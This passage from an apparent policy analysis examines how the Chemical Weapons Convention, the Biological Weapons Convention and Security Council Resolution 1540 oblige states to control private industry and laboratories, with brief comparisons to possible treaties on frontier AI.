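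Four tonnes of a mustard precursor is far more than a group like Aum Shinrikyo would need for an attack, so the inspection threshold makes more sense as a way to detect a government building a military stockpile. Protection against theft, or against a buyer with false papers, has to come from the company's own checks on its customers and from national rules on sales and exports, which fall under the broad duty in Article VI rather than the inspection system.

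### The UK National Authority in 2025

Britain's National Authority is a team in the energy ministry, which reports to Parliament each year. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the team deals with about 350 organisations, including companies and universities. The 1996 Act requires them to provide information on request and to admit OPCW inspectors.

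The UK met all its deadlines in 2025. It submitted the declaration covering past activities on 18 March, nearly two weeks early, and the two covering activities planned for 2026 on 20 August and 23 September, each about six weeks early. Organisations file their declarations through a secure online database, and the National Authority forwards them to the OPCW through another secure system.

Few British organisations now exceed the thresholds for scheduled chemicals. The report counts those that declared past activities:

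| Type of declaration | 1998 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Schedule 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Schedule 3 | 14 | 0 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 153 | 66 |
| Amounts below the thresholds, for national totals | Not collected | 253 |

The fall in bulk production is probably due to the decline of heavy chemical manufacturing in Britain, though the department offers no explanation. The last row matters more for supervision. Britain sets no minimum quantity for the figures it collects on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so organisations that use small amounts must also report. The National Authority knows which organisation each figure came from, but the OPCW receives the small amounts only as part of national totals, so it would not know about a particular British firm with half a tonne of thiodiglycol.

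Schedule 1 shows a similar difference. In 2025 the ministry licensed 11 organisations to produce, possess or use these chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes, two of which could produce them. Yet only one organisation made a Schedule 1 declaration, for the small-scale facility at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. The two licensed producers presumably stayed below the 100-gram limit, under which a laboratory need not declare anything to the OPCW. Licence holders must still report their production and use to the National Authority every year.

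OPCW inspectors visited Britain five times in 2025. Three visits were to plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, and the inspectors took and analysed samples at one of them. The other two were to Porton Down, one to the small-scale facility and one to the site where Britain stores and destroys old chemical weapons. Inspectors carried out no Schedule 2 inspections that year, compared with three in 2024.

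The national cap seems to matter even for a country of Britain's size. In 2024, 69 organisations declared unlisted chemicals and one declared a Schedule 3 chemical. If each had a single site, the formula allowed six inspections, and Britain received six. The department reported that every inspection in 2025 ended without unresolved issues and that the OPCW praised the sites' cooperation. Those results cover only organisations that filed declarations, and the tables cannot show whether any others should have filed.

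### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

The chemical industry took part in the negotiations from the 1980s. Trade associations advised government delegations in Geneva, and companies allowed trial inspections at their plants. In 1989, industry representatives from many countries backed a ban at a conference with governments in Canberra. The main American association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later lobbied the US Senate to approve the treaty.

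Companies had several reasons for this. They did not sell chemical weapons, so the ban cost them almost nothing. Their reputation was also at risk because Western firms had supplied equipment and precursors for Iraq's chemical weapons programme in the 1980s, sometimes without knowing the purpose. Some form of inspection was likely whether companies helped or not, and those that took part could argue for rules they could accept. The high thresholds for bulk chemicals, short inspections and strict confidentiality rules suited them, although governments also had military sites to protect and wanted some of the same limits.

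A treaty that restricted the training of frontier AI models would probably get less support from industry. The chemical industry did not want to sell the weapons that the Convention banned, whereas frontier developers do sell the most capable models. Developers might still support reporting and inspection rules for models they were allowed to keep training, especially if their competitors had to follow the same rules.

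Trade gave companies and governments a further reason to favour membership. Parties may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other parties, and the WTO's *International export regulations and controls* notes that the OPCW's governing bodies have confirmed this restriction. Three years after the Convention took effect, parties also had to stop transferring Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members or buying from them. Parties may still send Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member, but the non-member's government must certify who will use them and for what, and promise that nobody will pass them on.

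A state that stayed outside would therefore cut its own companies off from part of the world market. American industry made this argument in the 1997 Senate debate, when its association estimated that staying out could cost the United States up to about $600 million a year in exports. The association was lobbying for approval, and the Senate also had military and diplomatic reasons to consider. But the pressure on non-members grew as more states joined, because each new member closed another market to them. That pressure can now have little further effect, since 193 states have joined and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. At least the first three have security reasons for staying out that a loss of chemical trade is unlikely to outweigh.

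### Trade secrets

An inspector who checks a reactor for nerve agent may also learn how a company makes its most profitable product. The Convention's Confidentiality Annex limits this risk at each stage. The OPCW may request only the minimum information it needs, and a state can designate anything it supplies as confidential. Before or during a visit, the state may point out equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one plant can stay locked up there. The final report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

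Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, but their duty not to disclose what they learned has no time limit. If an inspector leaks a secret, the Director-General must impose disciplinary measures and, in a serious case, may waive the inspector's immunity so that a national court can hear the matter.

A company that suffers a loss has a weaker position. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. A special commission can consider confidentiality disputes only if they involve both a member state and the OPCW. The company cannot bring a case there, so it depends on its government to take up the complaint or provide a remedy in domestic law.

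Protecting confidential information can weaken verification, because a state could use confidentiality as an excuse to keep inspectors away from something illegal. The annex tries to prevent this by allowing protective measures only if the state still meets its obligation to demonstrate compliance. A state that hides a reactor, for example, has to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. AI developers would object more strongly on grounds of confidentiality, since inspectors who copied a model's parameters would have the product itself.

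### American conditions on inspections

The United States gave its companies more protection than the treaty does. Under the 1998 implementing Act, the government must first ask the owner of a site for consent, which the owner may refuse without giving a reason. If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant from a judge. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection, but a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The Act also lets companies sue the federal government for certain wrongs by OPCW inspectors, which fills part of the gap in liability described above.

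The warrant rules exist because the US Constitution protects business premises as well as homes against unreasonable searches. They are compatible with the Convention as long as judges grant the warrants, but if a judge refused one for an inspection the treaty requires, the United States would be in breach even though the company had acted lawfully.

Two other conditions have less to do with individual rights. The President may refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security, and no sample taken in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad. The first is hard to reconcile with Article VI, under which each party "shall grant" inspectors the access that the Verification Annex requires. For Schedule 3 sites and other plants, the annex allows off-site analysis only if the inspected state agrees, so a state may refuse to send samples abroad, but the rules for Schedule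 2 contain no such condition. Arms control specialists objected that other governments could claim the same exceptions, leaving the United States with no good answer if, say, a suspected violator refused an inspection on security grounds.

The Convention took effect in April 1997 and required a first declaration within 30 days. Congress passed the Act more than a year later, and the government published detailed rules for industry on declarations and inspections in the Federal Register (1999) on 30 December of that year. For more than two years, the United States, one of the Convention's main sponsors, could not make its own companies supply the data it had promised to the OPCW.

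### How many parties can supervise their plants

The laws needed for this work are the additional measures. The table gives the OPCW's count of the parties that reported each one in full.

| Additional measure | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for Schedule 1 production facilities | 93 | 114 |
| Declarations by other chemical production facilities | 96 | 118 |
| Reports on production, processing and consumption of Schedule 2 chemicals | 95 | 118 |
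| Inspectors' access to facilities | 95 | 118 |
| Protection of confidential information | 94 | 127 |

These numbers do not give a compliance rate, because many of the 193 parties have no declarable plant and do not need the measures, though some have adopted them anyway. More seriously, some parties that do have declarable plants have not reported any measures. Such a government may still send declarations and receive inspectors if its companies cooperate, but a company that refused to let inspectors in might not be breaking any national law.

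The number of parties reporting a legal basis for the initial declarations on their industrial facilities fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. The states or the Secretariat probably corrected inconsistent entries, since it is unlikely that so many states repealed their laws.

### New chemicals on the lists

Supervision by list works only if governments keep the list current. An ordinary amendment to the Convention fails if a single party votes against it, and it enters into force only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. Changes to the schedules follow a faster route. The Director-General evaluates a proposal within 60 days of receiving it, and the Executive Council then makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change, it is approved unless a party objects within 90 days, in which case the Conference decides. An approved change normally binds all parties 180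 days after they are notified of the approval, without ratification.

This is how the 2019 additions to Schedule 1 bound every party within months. National laws have changed much more slowly. By July 2025, only 82 parties had given effect to the additions in national law, while 99 had not done so or had not told the OPCW. Of those 99, 27 had no reported implementing law to amend, and the other 72 had at least some legislation.

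Adopting a complete set of initial measures does not ensure that a state keeps up with later changes. Every party in Eastern Europe reports such a set, but only 12 of 23 had implemented the changes, 4 were working on them, and 7 had not acted or had not reported. In the other regional groups, 21 of 29 Western European and other states had implemented the changes, as had 17 of 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean, 19 of 56 in Asia, and 13 of 52 in Africa.

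If a national law copies the Convention's lists instead of referring to them, the state has to amend the law whenever the lists change. Until it does, a laboratory that makes one of the new Schedule 1 agents for research may need no licence under national law, although its government already has to count the agent towards the one-tonne limit. Draft AI treaties that rely on technical thresholds would have to deal with the same delay, and their thresholds would probably need revision far more often than a list of nerve agents.

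## The Biological Weapons Convention's Article IV, a duty without an inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has about 190 parties and fifteen articles. Article IV extends the convention's ban to private persons, as Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But Article IV is a single sentence, and no organisation checks whether parties have carried it out.

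### What Article IV requires

Article IV requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production, acquisition, stockpiling or retention of biological weapons within its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. *National implementation at WG6* (2025), one of CBW Events' reports on the treaty's meetings, quotes the article in full. The article does not mention companies, individuals or criminal law, but a state that must prevent production on its territory has to stop everyone there from producing these weapons. CBW Events also reads the treaty as covering all activities in a country, not only the government's own.

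The duty to prohibit requires a legal rule, but the duty to prevent requires more, as a 1995 American case illustrates. Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Congress had made it a crime in 1990 to possess such agents for use as a weapon, but prosecutors could not easily prove that purpose. Harris was convicted only of wire fraud, for false statements in his order. The United States had prohibited biological weapons but had done little to control who could obtain the organisms.

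The phrase "any necessary measures" lets each government initially decide what is necessary. A government with no biotechnology industry may conclude that it needs no new law, and nobody is assigned to review that conclusion. Britain passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974, before the treaty took effect, while the United States joined in 1975 and had no criminal statute for fifteen years. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IV does not require a party to punish its nationals for acts abroad, set up a National Authority or tell other parties what laws it has passed.

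As in the chemical treaty, the ban depends on purpose, a rule that CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls the "general purpose criterion". The ban therefore covers pathogens not yet discovered, so a statute limited to a list of known agents would be too narrow.

### What the review conferences added

Review conferences, held about every five years, have gradually spelled out what Article IV covers. In 2011 and 2016 they called on states to adopt legislative, administrative and judicial measures, "including penal legislation", and to keep biological agents secure in laboratories and during transport. They also asked states to apply these measures to their nationals' acts abroad, if their constitutions and international law allow it. That request covers companies as well as people, so it is wider than the corresponding duty in the Chemical Weapons Convention,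 though much weaker in form.

The understandings on trade belong mainly to Article III, which forbids states to transfer biological weapons to anyone or help anyone make them. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the conferences of 2006, 2011 and 2016 called for "effective national export controls", so that transfers go ahead only for permitted uses. Also according to the draft, six conferences told states not to use Article III to restrict legitimate transfers. Exporting and importing governments can therefore both cite the conferences in a dispute over a refused licence.

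These understandings have some legal weight. The general law of treaties requires interpreters to take into account later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning, and the conferences adopt their final declarations by consensus. However, a declaration cannot amend the treaty, and diplomats use "calls upon" for recommendations. One can reasonably conclude that "necessary measures" normally include a criminal law and some control over laboratories, so a state with neither would struggle to show that it complied. A state that did not punish its companies for acts abroad would probably not be in breach, because the request on that point is conditional.

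The most recent set of understandings dates from 2016. At the 2022 conference, the parties could not agree on an article-by-article review and adopted only decisions about future work.

### Voluntary forms and a small support unit

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent body | OPCW, with about 500 staff | Support unit with four posts, one of them temporary |
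| Information on facilities | Compulsory declarations | Voluntary annual forms |
| Routine inspections | Yes, at declared sites | None |
| Response to a suspected breach | Challenge inspection | Consultations, or a complaint to the Security Council |
| Information on national laws | Compulsory reports | One of the voluntary forms |

Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto an investigation of a complaint. In 2022, Russia brought accusations of biological weapons activity by the United States and Ukraine to the Council, which rejected them (Littlewood and Lentzos, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2024). Even if the complaints procedure worked well, it would be of little use against a government that had only failed to pass a law.

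The parties introduced the annual forms, called confidence-building measures, in 1986 and expanded them in 1991. States use them to report on high-security laboratories, biodefence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. On Form E, a government marks whether it has laws, regulations or other measures on the activities banned by Article I, on exports and imports of micro-organisms and toxins, and on biosafety and biosecurity. It also marks whether it has changed any of them in the past year. Nobody checks whether the laws cover what the treaty requires or whether officials enforce them.

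For most of the forms' history, fewer than half of the parties submitted them, though the share has risen in recent years to a little over half. Many governments regard the forms as a political commitment because the review conferences agreed on them, but the treaty does not mention them, and a state that never files does not breach it. The BWC Working Group proposed more training and letting states that find the forms difficult submit them in stages. The United States has proposed that the group consider turning some forms into compulsory annual declarations, according to Littlewood and Lentzos.

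The parties created the Implementation Support Unit in 2006 with three full-time staff, and in 2022 they added one post that runs until 2027. The unit organises meetings, collects the forms and helps governments that ask. CBW Events' *WG6 discussions on national implementation and mechanism details* (2025) notes that the unit's workshops on national implementation depend on voluntary contributions, which makes them hard to plan.

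The biological treaty has no official count of implementing laws, because it has so few staff and no compulsory reports. Under the chemical treaty, by comparison, 166 of 193 parties report some legislation to the OPCW. Form E cannot supply a count for the biological treaty, because close to half of the parties do not file. The most useful public source is probably the BWC National Implementation Measures Database kept by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. It collects national measures, but a measure's inclusion is not an official finding that it is complete.

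Anyone producing a total would first have to decide what a complete law includes. Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that efforts to strengthen the treaty must cover not only threats to people but also threats to agriculture and materiel and threats enabled by AI. A statute that banned only weapons against humans would be too narrow, since the treaty also protects animals and plants.

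The lack of inspections probably weakens national laws too. CBW Events argues that international visits encourage governments to keep their data accurate, and that without them states have less reason to maintain strict controls at home. A ministry that expects inspectors needs the power to admit them and to obtain records from companies. Under the biological treaty, a ministry can lack both powers without ever being questioned about it from abroad.

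### The protocol that failed in 2001

The parties once came close to creating an inspectorate. A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, which spent more than six years negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty binding on states that joined it. By spring 2001 its chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. States would have had to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other facilities. A new organisation would have visited randomly selected declared sites and investigated suspected breaches.

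On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter states that sought biological weapons, and would put national security and "confidential business information" at risk. The US government also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls. Negotiations stopped, and at the review conference that December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The other parties did not accept this, and the conference had to adjourn for a year.

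American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits for years. Their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, accepted that inspectors might investigate a specific suspicion but opposed visits without one. A visitor might learn how a company made a product or what it planned to make next. In biotechnology, the most valuable secret may also be a living organism. Unlike a chemical sample, a sample of a production strain may be used to grow more.

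The industry also had less to gain from inspections than chemical companies did, because the biological protocol offered it no commercial benefit comparable to the chemical treaty's protection of export markets. American drug companies mostly tried to limit the visits or keep them out of the protocol.

The effect of the industry's opposition on the decision is harder to judge. The negotiators had already given governments wide control over what visitors could see, largely to protect commercial and military secrets, so supporters of the protocol could answer that companies had little to fear. But visitors would also find less under those terms, which strengthened the American complaint that the protocol would not catch violators. The United States was also still dissatisfied with the protection of secrets.

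Military secrecy probably mattered at least as much. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had run secret biodefence projects, some of which other governments might have considered close to the treaty's limits. Declarations and visits could have exposed them. The Bush administration was also sceptical of multilateral arms control, so it might have rejected the text even if the drug industry had supported it.

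Littlewood and Lentzos argue that lists of pathogens and accounting for quantities, which Russia still favours, cannot work for this treaty because the ban depends on an activity's purpose. The chemical treaty's thresholds in tonnes are useful partly because large stocks suggest a military programme. But a small biological culture can grow into a large one, so the amount in a freezer on the day of a visit proves little.

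### The anthrax letters and American laboratories

Weeks after the protocol failed, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

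If the FBI was right, the danger came from a government employee whose job gave him lawful access. Existing rules did little to prevent this kind of threat. After the Harris case, Congress had ordered controls on dangerous organisms and toxins known as select agents. But from 1997, laboratories had to register only if they sent or received them, so the government had no full list of who possessed what.

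Congress filled much of this gap within nine months of the attacks. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess biological agents in a type or quantity that a peaceful purpose could not reasonably justify. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that the owner wanted a weapon, which had been difficult in Harris's case. The Act also barred certain people, including some with criminal convictions, from possessing select agents.

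A second law, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, requires laboratories that hold select agents to register unless they are exempt. Laboratories must secure the agents and keep records, and federal officials can inspect the laboratories. The FBI checks the people who will have access to the agents. The health and agriculture departments run the scheme jointly, and it applies to companies, universities and government laboratories.

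The United States thus subjected its own laboratories to registration, record-keeping and inspection, which was much of what it had refused to accept internationally. The two positions are compatible because a federal inspector can keep a company's secrets within the country and does not report to other governments. Congress did not need a more detailed treaty to act. Article IV had required prevention since 1975, but the possession rules came only after an attack.

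The new scheme had drawbacks and gaps. Some laboratories gave up or destroyed their collections instead of registering, which left fewer sites to guard but also deprived researchers of material. A background check would probably not have stopped Ivins, a long-serving scientist with no criminal record. In 2012, after the FBI had named him, the government added continuing assessments of staff who work with the most dangerous agents. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an army laboratory in Utah, which was registered and subject to inspection, had for years sent out live anthrax samples that its staff believed they had killed. The shipments had reached nearly 200 laboratories, some of them abroad.

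### The Working Group of 2023 to 2026

No formal talks on verification took place for two decades after 2001. The 2022 review conference then set up a Working Group to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty, including "possible legally-binding measures". The group works by consensus and received 60 meeting days over four years. Littlewood and Lentzos describe a schedule that set aside ten days for compliance and verification and five for national implementation, one of the group's seven topics.

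The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 proposes modest steps on national implementation. Under it, states "should be encouraged" to review and update their laws, name national contact points and adopt voluntary codes of conduct. They should also encourage private laboratories to uphold the highest possible standards of safety and security. The draft contains no model law, no deadline for legislation and no duty to report on it. In 2003, by contrast, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention set a deadline for legislation, though they did not punish those who missed it.

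India and the United States offered more detail in a joint paper, which India presented on 19 August 2025. According to India's *Statement* (2025), their National Implementation Framework would include:

- safety and security management in domestic facilities
- identification and monitoring of high-risk agents
- oversight of research that could also serve hostile purposes
- domestic systems for reporting incidents, along with education and training

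This resembles the laboratory regulations the United States adopted after 2001. But India described the measures as "guidance or options" that each state could adapt, so a government that ignored all of them would not break any new commitment.

India also wanted to discuss national implementation separately from compliance, so that a dispute over one would not hold up the other. That makes sense as a negotiating tactic, since verification has divided the parties for decades, but states could then agree on better laws without agreeing on any way to check them. In February 2026 the United States proposed that future talks on verification focus on Articles I and II, which require a state to forgo biological weapons itself and to destroy any it has. CBW Events reported that many delegations objected. The proposal would leave a state's control of its private laboratories under Article IV outside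 the main focus of verification.

Progress on the text as a whole was slow until 2026. The December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). At the annual meeting of all parties the following week, governments could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the meeting's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). They did agree to hold three more Working Group sessions in 2026.

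By the end of the February session, delegations had agreed on about 75% of the text, at least informally. By the end of the ninth session, held in Geneva from 17 to 21 August, they had agreed on 93.5%, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They settled the section on confidence-building measures and almost all of the points that future verification talks might cover. These percentages overstate how close delegations are to a result, because any government can reopen an agreed paragraph until the group adopts the whole report, and the hardest disputes are in the remaining text.

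One of those disputes concerns controls on exports by companies. On 20 August the United States proposed a sentence calling national transfer controls important for preventing proliferation. Belarus objected and asked who would decide whether a measure served that aim, according to a machine transcript published by the United Nations (2026). China and Iran wanted the neighbouring paragraph to mention Article X, which promotes peaceful cooperation, specifically. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, from the non-governmental security organisation NTI, also lists transfer controls among the most contested issues.

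CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while most others broadly supported the draft. The United States also held up some paragraphs, including one on whether bodies such as the European Union could contribute to an assistance fund. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the "whole process risks imploding".

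UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the tenth and last planned session for 7 to 11 December 2026. If delegates adopt the report, its recommendations on all seven topics will go to the 2027 review conference. That conference would also decide whether to create two new bodies, one to organise international assistance and one to review scientific developments. The October 2025 draft would enlarge the support unit to seven staff, but delegates left the number blank in February 2026.

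The 2027 conference is also expected to set up another working group, this time on compliance and verification. Under the October 2025 draft, that group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site checks and a possible permanent organisation, all of which were in the protocol rejected in 2001. It would report to the review conference due in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner.

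## Security Council Resolution 1540, a duty imposed on every state

In 2004 the Security Council made export controls compulsory for every UN member through Resolution 1540, without negotiating a treaty. In August 2026 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention were still arguing over one sentence about such controls. Resolution 1540 covers nuclear as well as biological weapons. The main nuclear treaty, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), limits what governments may transfer or acquire but does not require them to punish private persons.

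### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that served a European uranium company. He took designs for gas centrifuges home to Pakistan. Centrifuges enrich uranium for reactors or, at higher levels, for bombs. Khan later ran the Pakistani laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's weapons. From the 1980s he and a group of foreign businessmen also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

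In October 2003 a German-owned ship on its way to Libya was diverted to an Italian port, where officials found containers full of centrifuge parts. The engineering company in Malaysia that made them said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. A Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai had placed the order, and a Swiss engineer had helped supervise the work. Malaysia did not pass a general law on exports of this kind until 2010. Dubai was a busy trading port where goods could change owner and destination with little scrutiny. Each government could see at most one stage of the deal, and no stage on its own looked much like a nuclear weapons programme.

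How private the network was remains in dispute. In February 2004 Khan said on television that he had acted without his government's permission, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Khan later disowned the confession. RFE/RL reported at the time that Pakistan admitted his involvement but stressed that it now controlled its nuclear material. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), Pakistan's ambassador said that his country had itself detected and dismantled the network. India's ambassador answered that states could not escape accountability by blaming proliferation on private enterprise.

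Khan's network was one of the reasons for the resolution. President George W. Bush had asked the Council for a resolution in September 2003, a few weeks before the ship reached Italy, and the sponsors spoke at least as much about al-Qaeda as about smugglers. But Khan's exposure gave them a recent case of dealers supplying nuclear technology from countries that had little law against it.

### Paragraphs 1 to 3

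Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. Under paragraph 2, each state must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using these weapons, "in particular for terrorist purposes". The laws must also prohibit attempting, joining as an accomplice in, assisting or financing these acts. The ban applies only to non-state actors, so it does not restrict the nuclear powers' own arsenals.

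Paragraph 2 is looser than the penal clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It does not mention criminal penalties, and it does not require a state to punish its nationals for what they do abroad, so a state that punished private weapons work only on its own territory would still satisfy the wording. However, France and the United States, two of the sponsors, both described the aim as criminalising such work, and a ban on private nuclear weapons probably could not be effective without a criminal penalty.

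The resolution's definition of a non-state actor covers anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State in conducting activities" within its scope. Even a state employee therefore meets the definition when the state has not lawfully authorised the activity. A government scientist who sells designs without authorisation is a non-state actor in making that sale. If Pakistan's leaders had lawfully authorised Khan's exports, he would have fallen outside the definition and the exports would have been acts of Pakistan.

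Paragraph 3 requires "domestic controls" over weapons and what the resolution calls related materials, and it does not mention non-state actors at all. It therefore applies to lawful factories, laboratories, banks and shipping firms. As set out in the text that the UN Security Council adopted, states must:

- account for sensitive items and secure them during production, use, storage and transport
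- protect them physically
- police their borders against illicit trafficking and brokering
- control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, along with the funds and services behind them, and check who the end user is

Many of the measures on this list address weaknesses that Khan's suppliers exploited. An export law might have required the Malaysian company to apply for a licence, and a check on the end user might have led officials to ask why an oil firm in Dubai needed the parts. Rules on re-export and brokering would have applied to the middleman. Paragraph 2 would have been less useful, because the dealers mostly sold parts and designs, not weapons, and their customers were governments.

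States may find it hard to know what paragraph 3 requires them to control. Related materials are those that could be used to design, make or use the weapons and that are covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or a state's own control list. The resolution contains no list, and paragraph 6 only calls on states to draw one up when necessary. South Africa warned in the debate that governments would end up with many conflicting lists, and that the controls could affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. Pakistan said that lists written by supplier groups could not automatically be imposed on states outside those groups. An AI model that could help someone design a pathogen would count as related material only if one of these treaties, arrangements or national lists covered it.

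Paragraph 8 also asks states, but does not require them, to work with industry and inform it of its obligations. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter on the resolution from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes a March 2026 meeting that UNODA staff and the Council's experts held with DHL, a logistics company that screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, US and EU sanctions lists. DHL operates in more than 220 countries and territories, so its screening may reach places where the customs service does little. But the company designs these checks itself, and screening against sanctions lists would not have caught an unlisted front company in Dubai.

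### "Appropriate" and "effective"

Paragraph 2 requires "appropriate effective laws", and paragraph 3 repeats both adjectives several times, but the resolution defines neither. Switzerland complained before the vote that the phrase was not precise enough, but the sponsors changed the wording only slightly.

"Appropriate" probably lets a state fit its laws to its circumstances, so a country with no nuclear industry does not need a system for counting reactor fuel. It may still need border controls, because smugglers can use its ports. "Effective" probably limits that freedom, since a law that nobody enforces, or that sets a trivial fine for selling centrifuge parts, would hardly qualify. No institution is responsible for making binding decisions about the minimum a particular state must do.

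The vagueness was partly deliberate. Brazil had asked for wording that respected the independence of national parliaments, and paragraph 2 lets states act "in accordance with their national procedures". After the vote, the United States said that each state would review its own laws and determine what it still needed, according to the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004).

In September 2025 the committee that oversees the resolution approved its first technical reference guide, on export controls. The guide may help officials draft a law, but it is voluntary, so a state that ignores it does not breach the resolution.

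### Why the resolution binds states that never agreed to it

Resolution 1540 binds states through the general consent they gave when they joined the UN Charter, whereas a new treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Under Article 25 of the Charter, every member agrees to accept and carry out the Security Council's decisions, even if it voted against them or had no seat on the Council. Chapter VII lets the Council take binding measures once it finds a threat to peace, and the resolution begins by affirming that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is such a threat.

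Pakistan pointed out that only paragraphs 1 to 5 of the resolution, which begin with the word "decides", create legally binding obligations. Those that begin with "calls upon" are recommendations. The sponsors had grouped the binding paragraphs together at Pakistan's request.

The resolution therefore reaches states that have stayed outside the treaties. Israel and Egypt have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but both must prohibit private persons from making chemical weapons. India and Pakistan have not joined the NPT, but they must control exports of nuclear technology. In the debate, New Zealand welcomed this wider reach as a way to close a major gap. The resolution does not require any state to join a treaty, and paragraph 5 rules out any reading that would change the rights and duties of states that have joined.

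Several governments doubted that Chapter VII was necessary. Brazil and Algeria argued that Article 25 already made the Council's decisions binding. Others feared invoking the chapter because it also provides for sanctions and military force. Cuba suspected that the United States might treat the resolution as permission to stop foreign ships. The British representative had already told the meeting that the resolution did not authorise enforcement action, which "would require a new Council decision". The sponsors also dropped a reference to interdiction (intercepting cargo) at China's request.

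### The Council as world legislature

The Council had normally used Chapter VII to deal with a particular crisis, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted Resolution 1373, which required all states to take measures against terrorism in general, including its financing. Resolution 1540 was the second such general rule. It had no end date and required parliaments to legislate on a subject the Council had chosen.

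About 50 governments spoke in the open debate on 22 April 2004, according to the United Nations. Almost all supported the aim, but many objected to the method. Pakistan questioned whether the Council had the right to prescribe legislation, and thought a body in which five nuclear powers hold a veto should not oversee non-proliferation. It also denied that the danger was imminent enough to count as a threat to peace under the Charter. Indonesia said that states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily. India, which had no seat on the Council, asked "who will monitor the monitors?" and feared that the resolution could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, where every state has a vote.

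Some supporters accepted that the Council was making law. Spain, a sponsor, said that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community" and should therefore consult widely. Algeria said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but that the urgency and the lack of binding rules justified an exception. Switzerland also accepted an exception, provided that states treated the result as provisional. Singapore said that a treaty would be better, but that negotiating one could take years.

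The sponsors had reasons unrelated to terrorism for wanting a quick vote. The Arms Control Association, an American non-governmental organisation, reported that US officials wanted the vote held before Pakistan, the most sceptical member, took over the Council's presidency in May. By Pakistan's account, the five permanent members had already negotiated among themselves for five months. Datan describes how the text changed from mainly a counter-proliferation initiative into a narrower code of conduct that those five could agree on.

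Scholars later took up the dispute. Stefan Talmon, a professor of international law, argued in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2005 that the Council may lay down general rules, but only as far as peace and security require. Opponents answered that Chapter VII exists for particular emergencies, and that states should address a lasting, general danger by treaty. The Charter's text does not settle the point. It does not require a threat to peace to come from a particular country, but the measures it lists, such as trade embargoes and blockades, suggest that its drafters had specific conflicts in mind. No court has a general power to review the Council's decisions, so the dispute has never been authoritatively resolved.

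One reply to the critics is that all 15 Council members, including Algeria and Pakistan, voted for the resolution on 28 April. Pakistan explained that the sponsors had revised the draft three times and had met its main concerns. One change, the word "henceforth", made clear that the resolution did not apply to past events, which presumably mattered to a government that had just pardoned Khan. After voting in favour, Pakistan still declared that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", although the resolution required every state to pass laws. The unanimous vote also does little to answer any objections from the other 176 states that were then UN members, since they had no vote.

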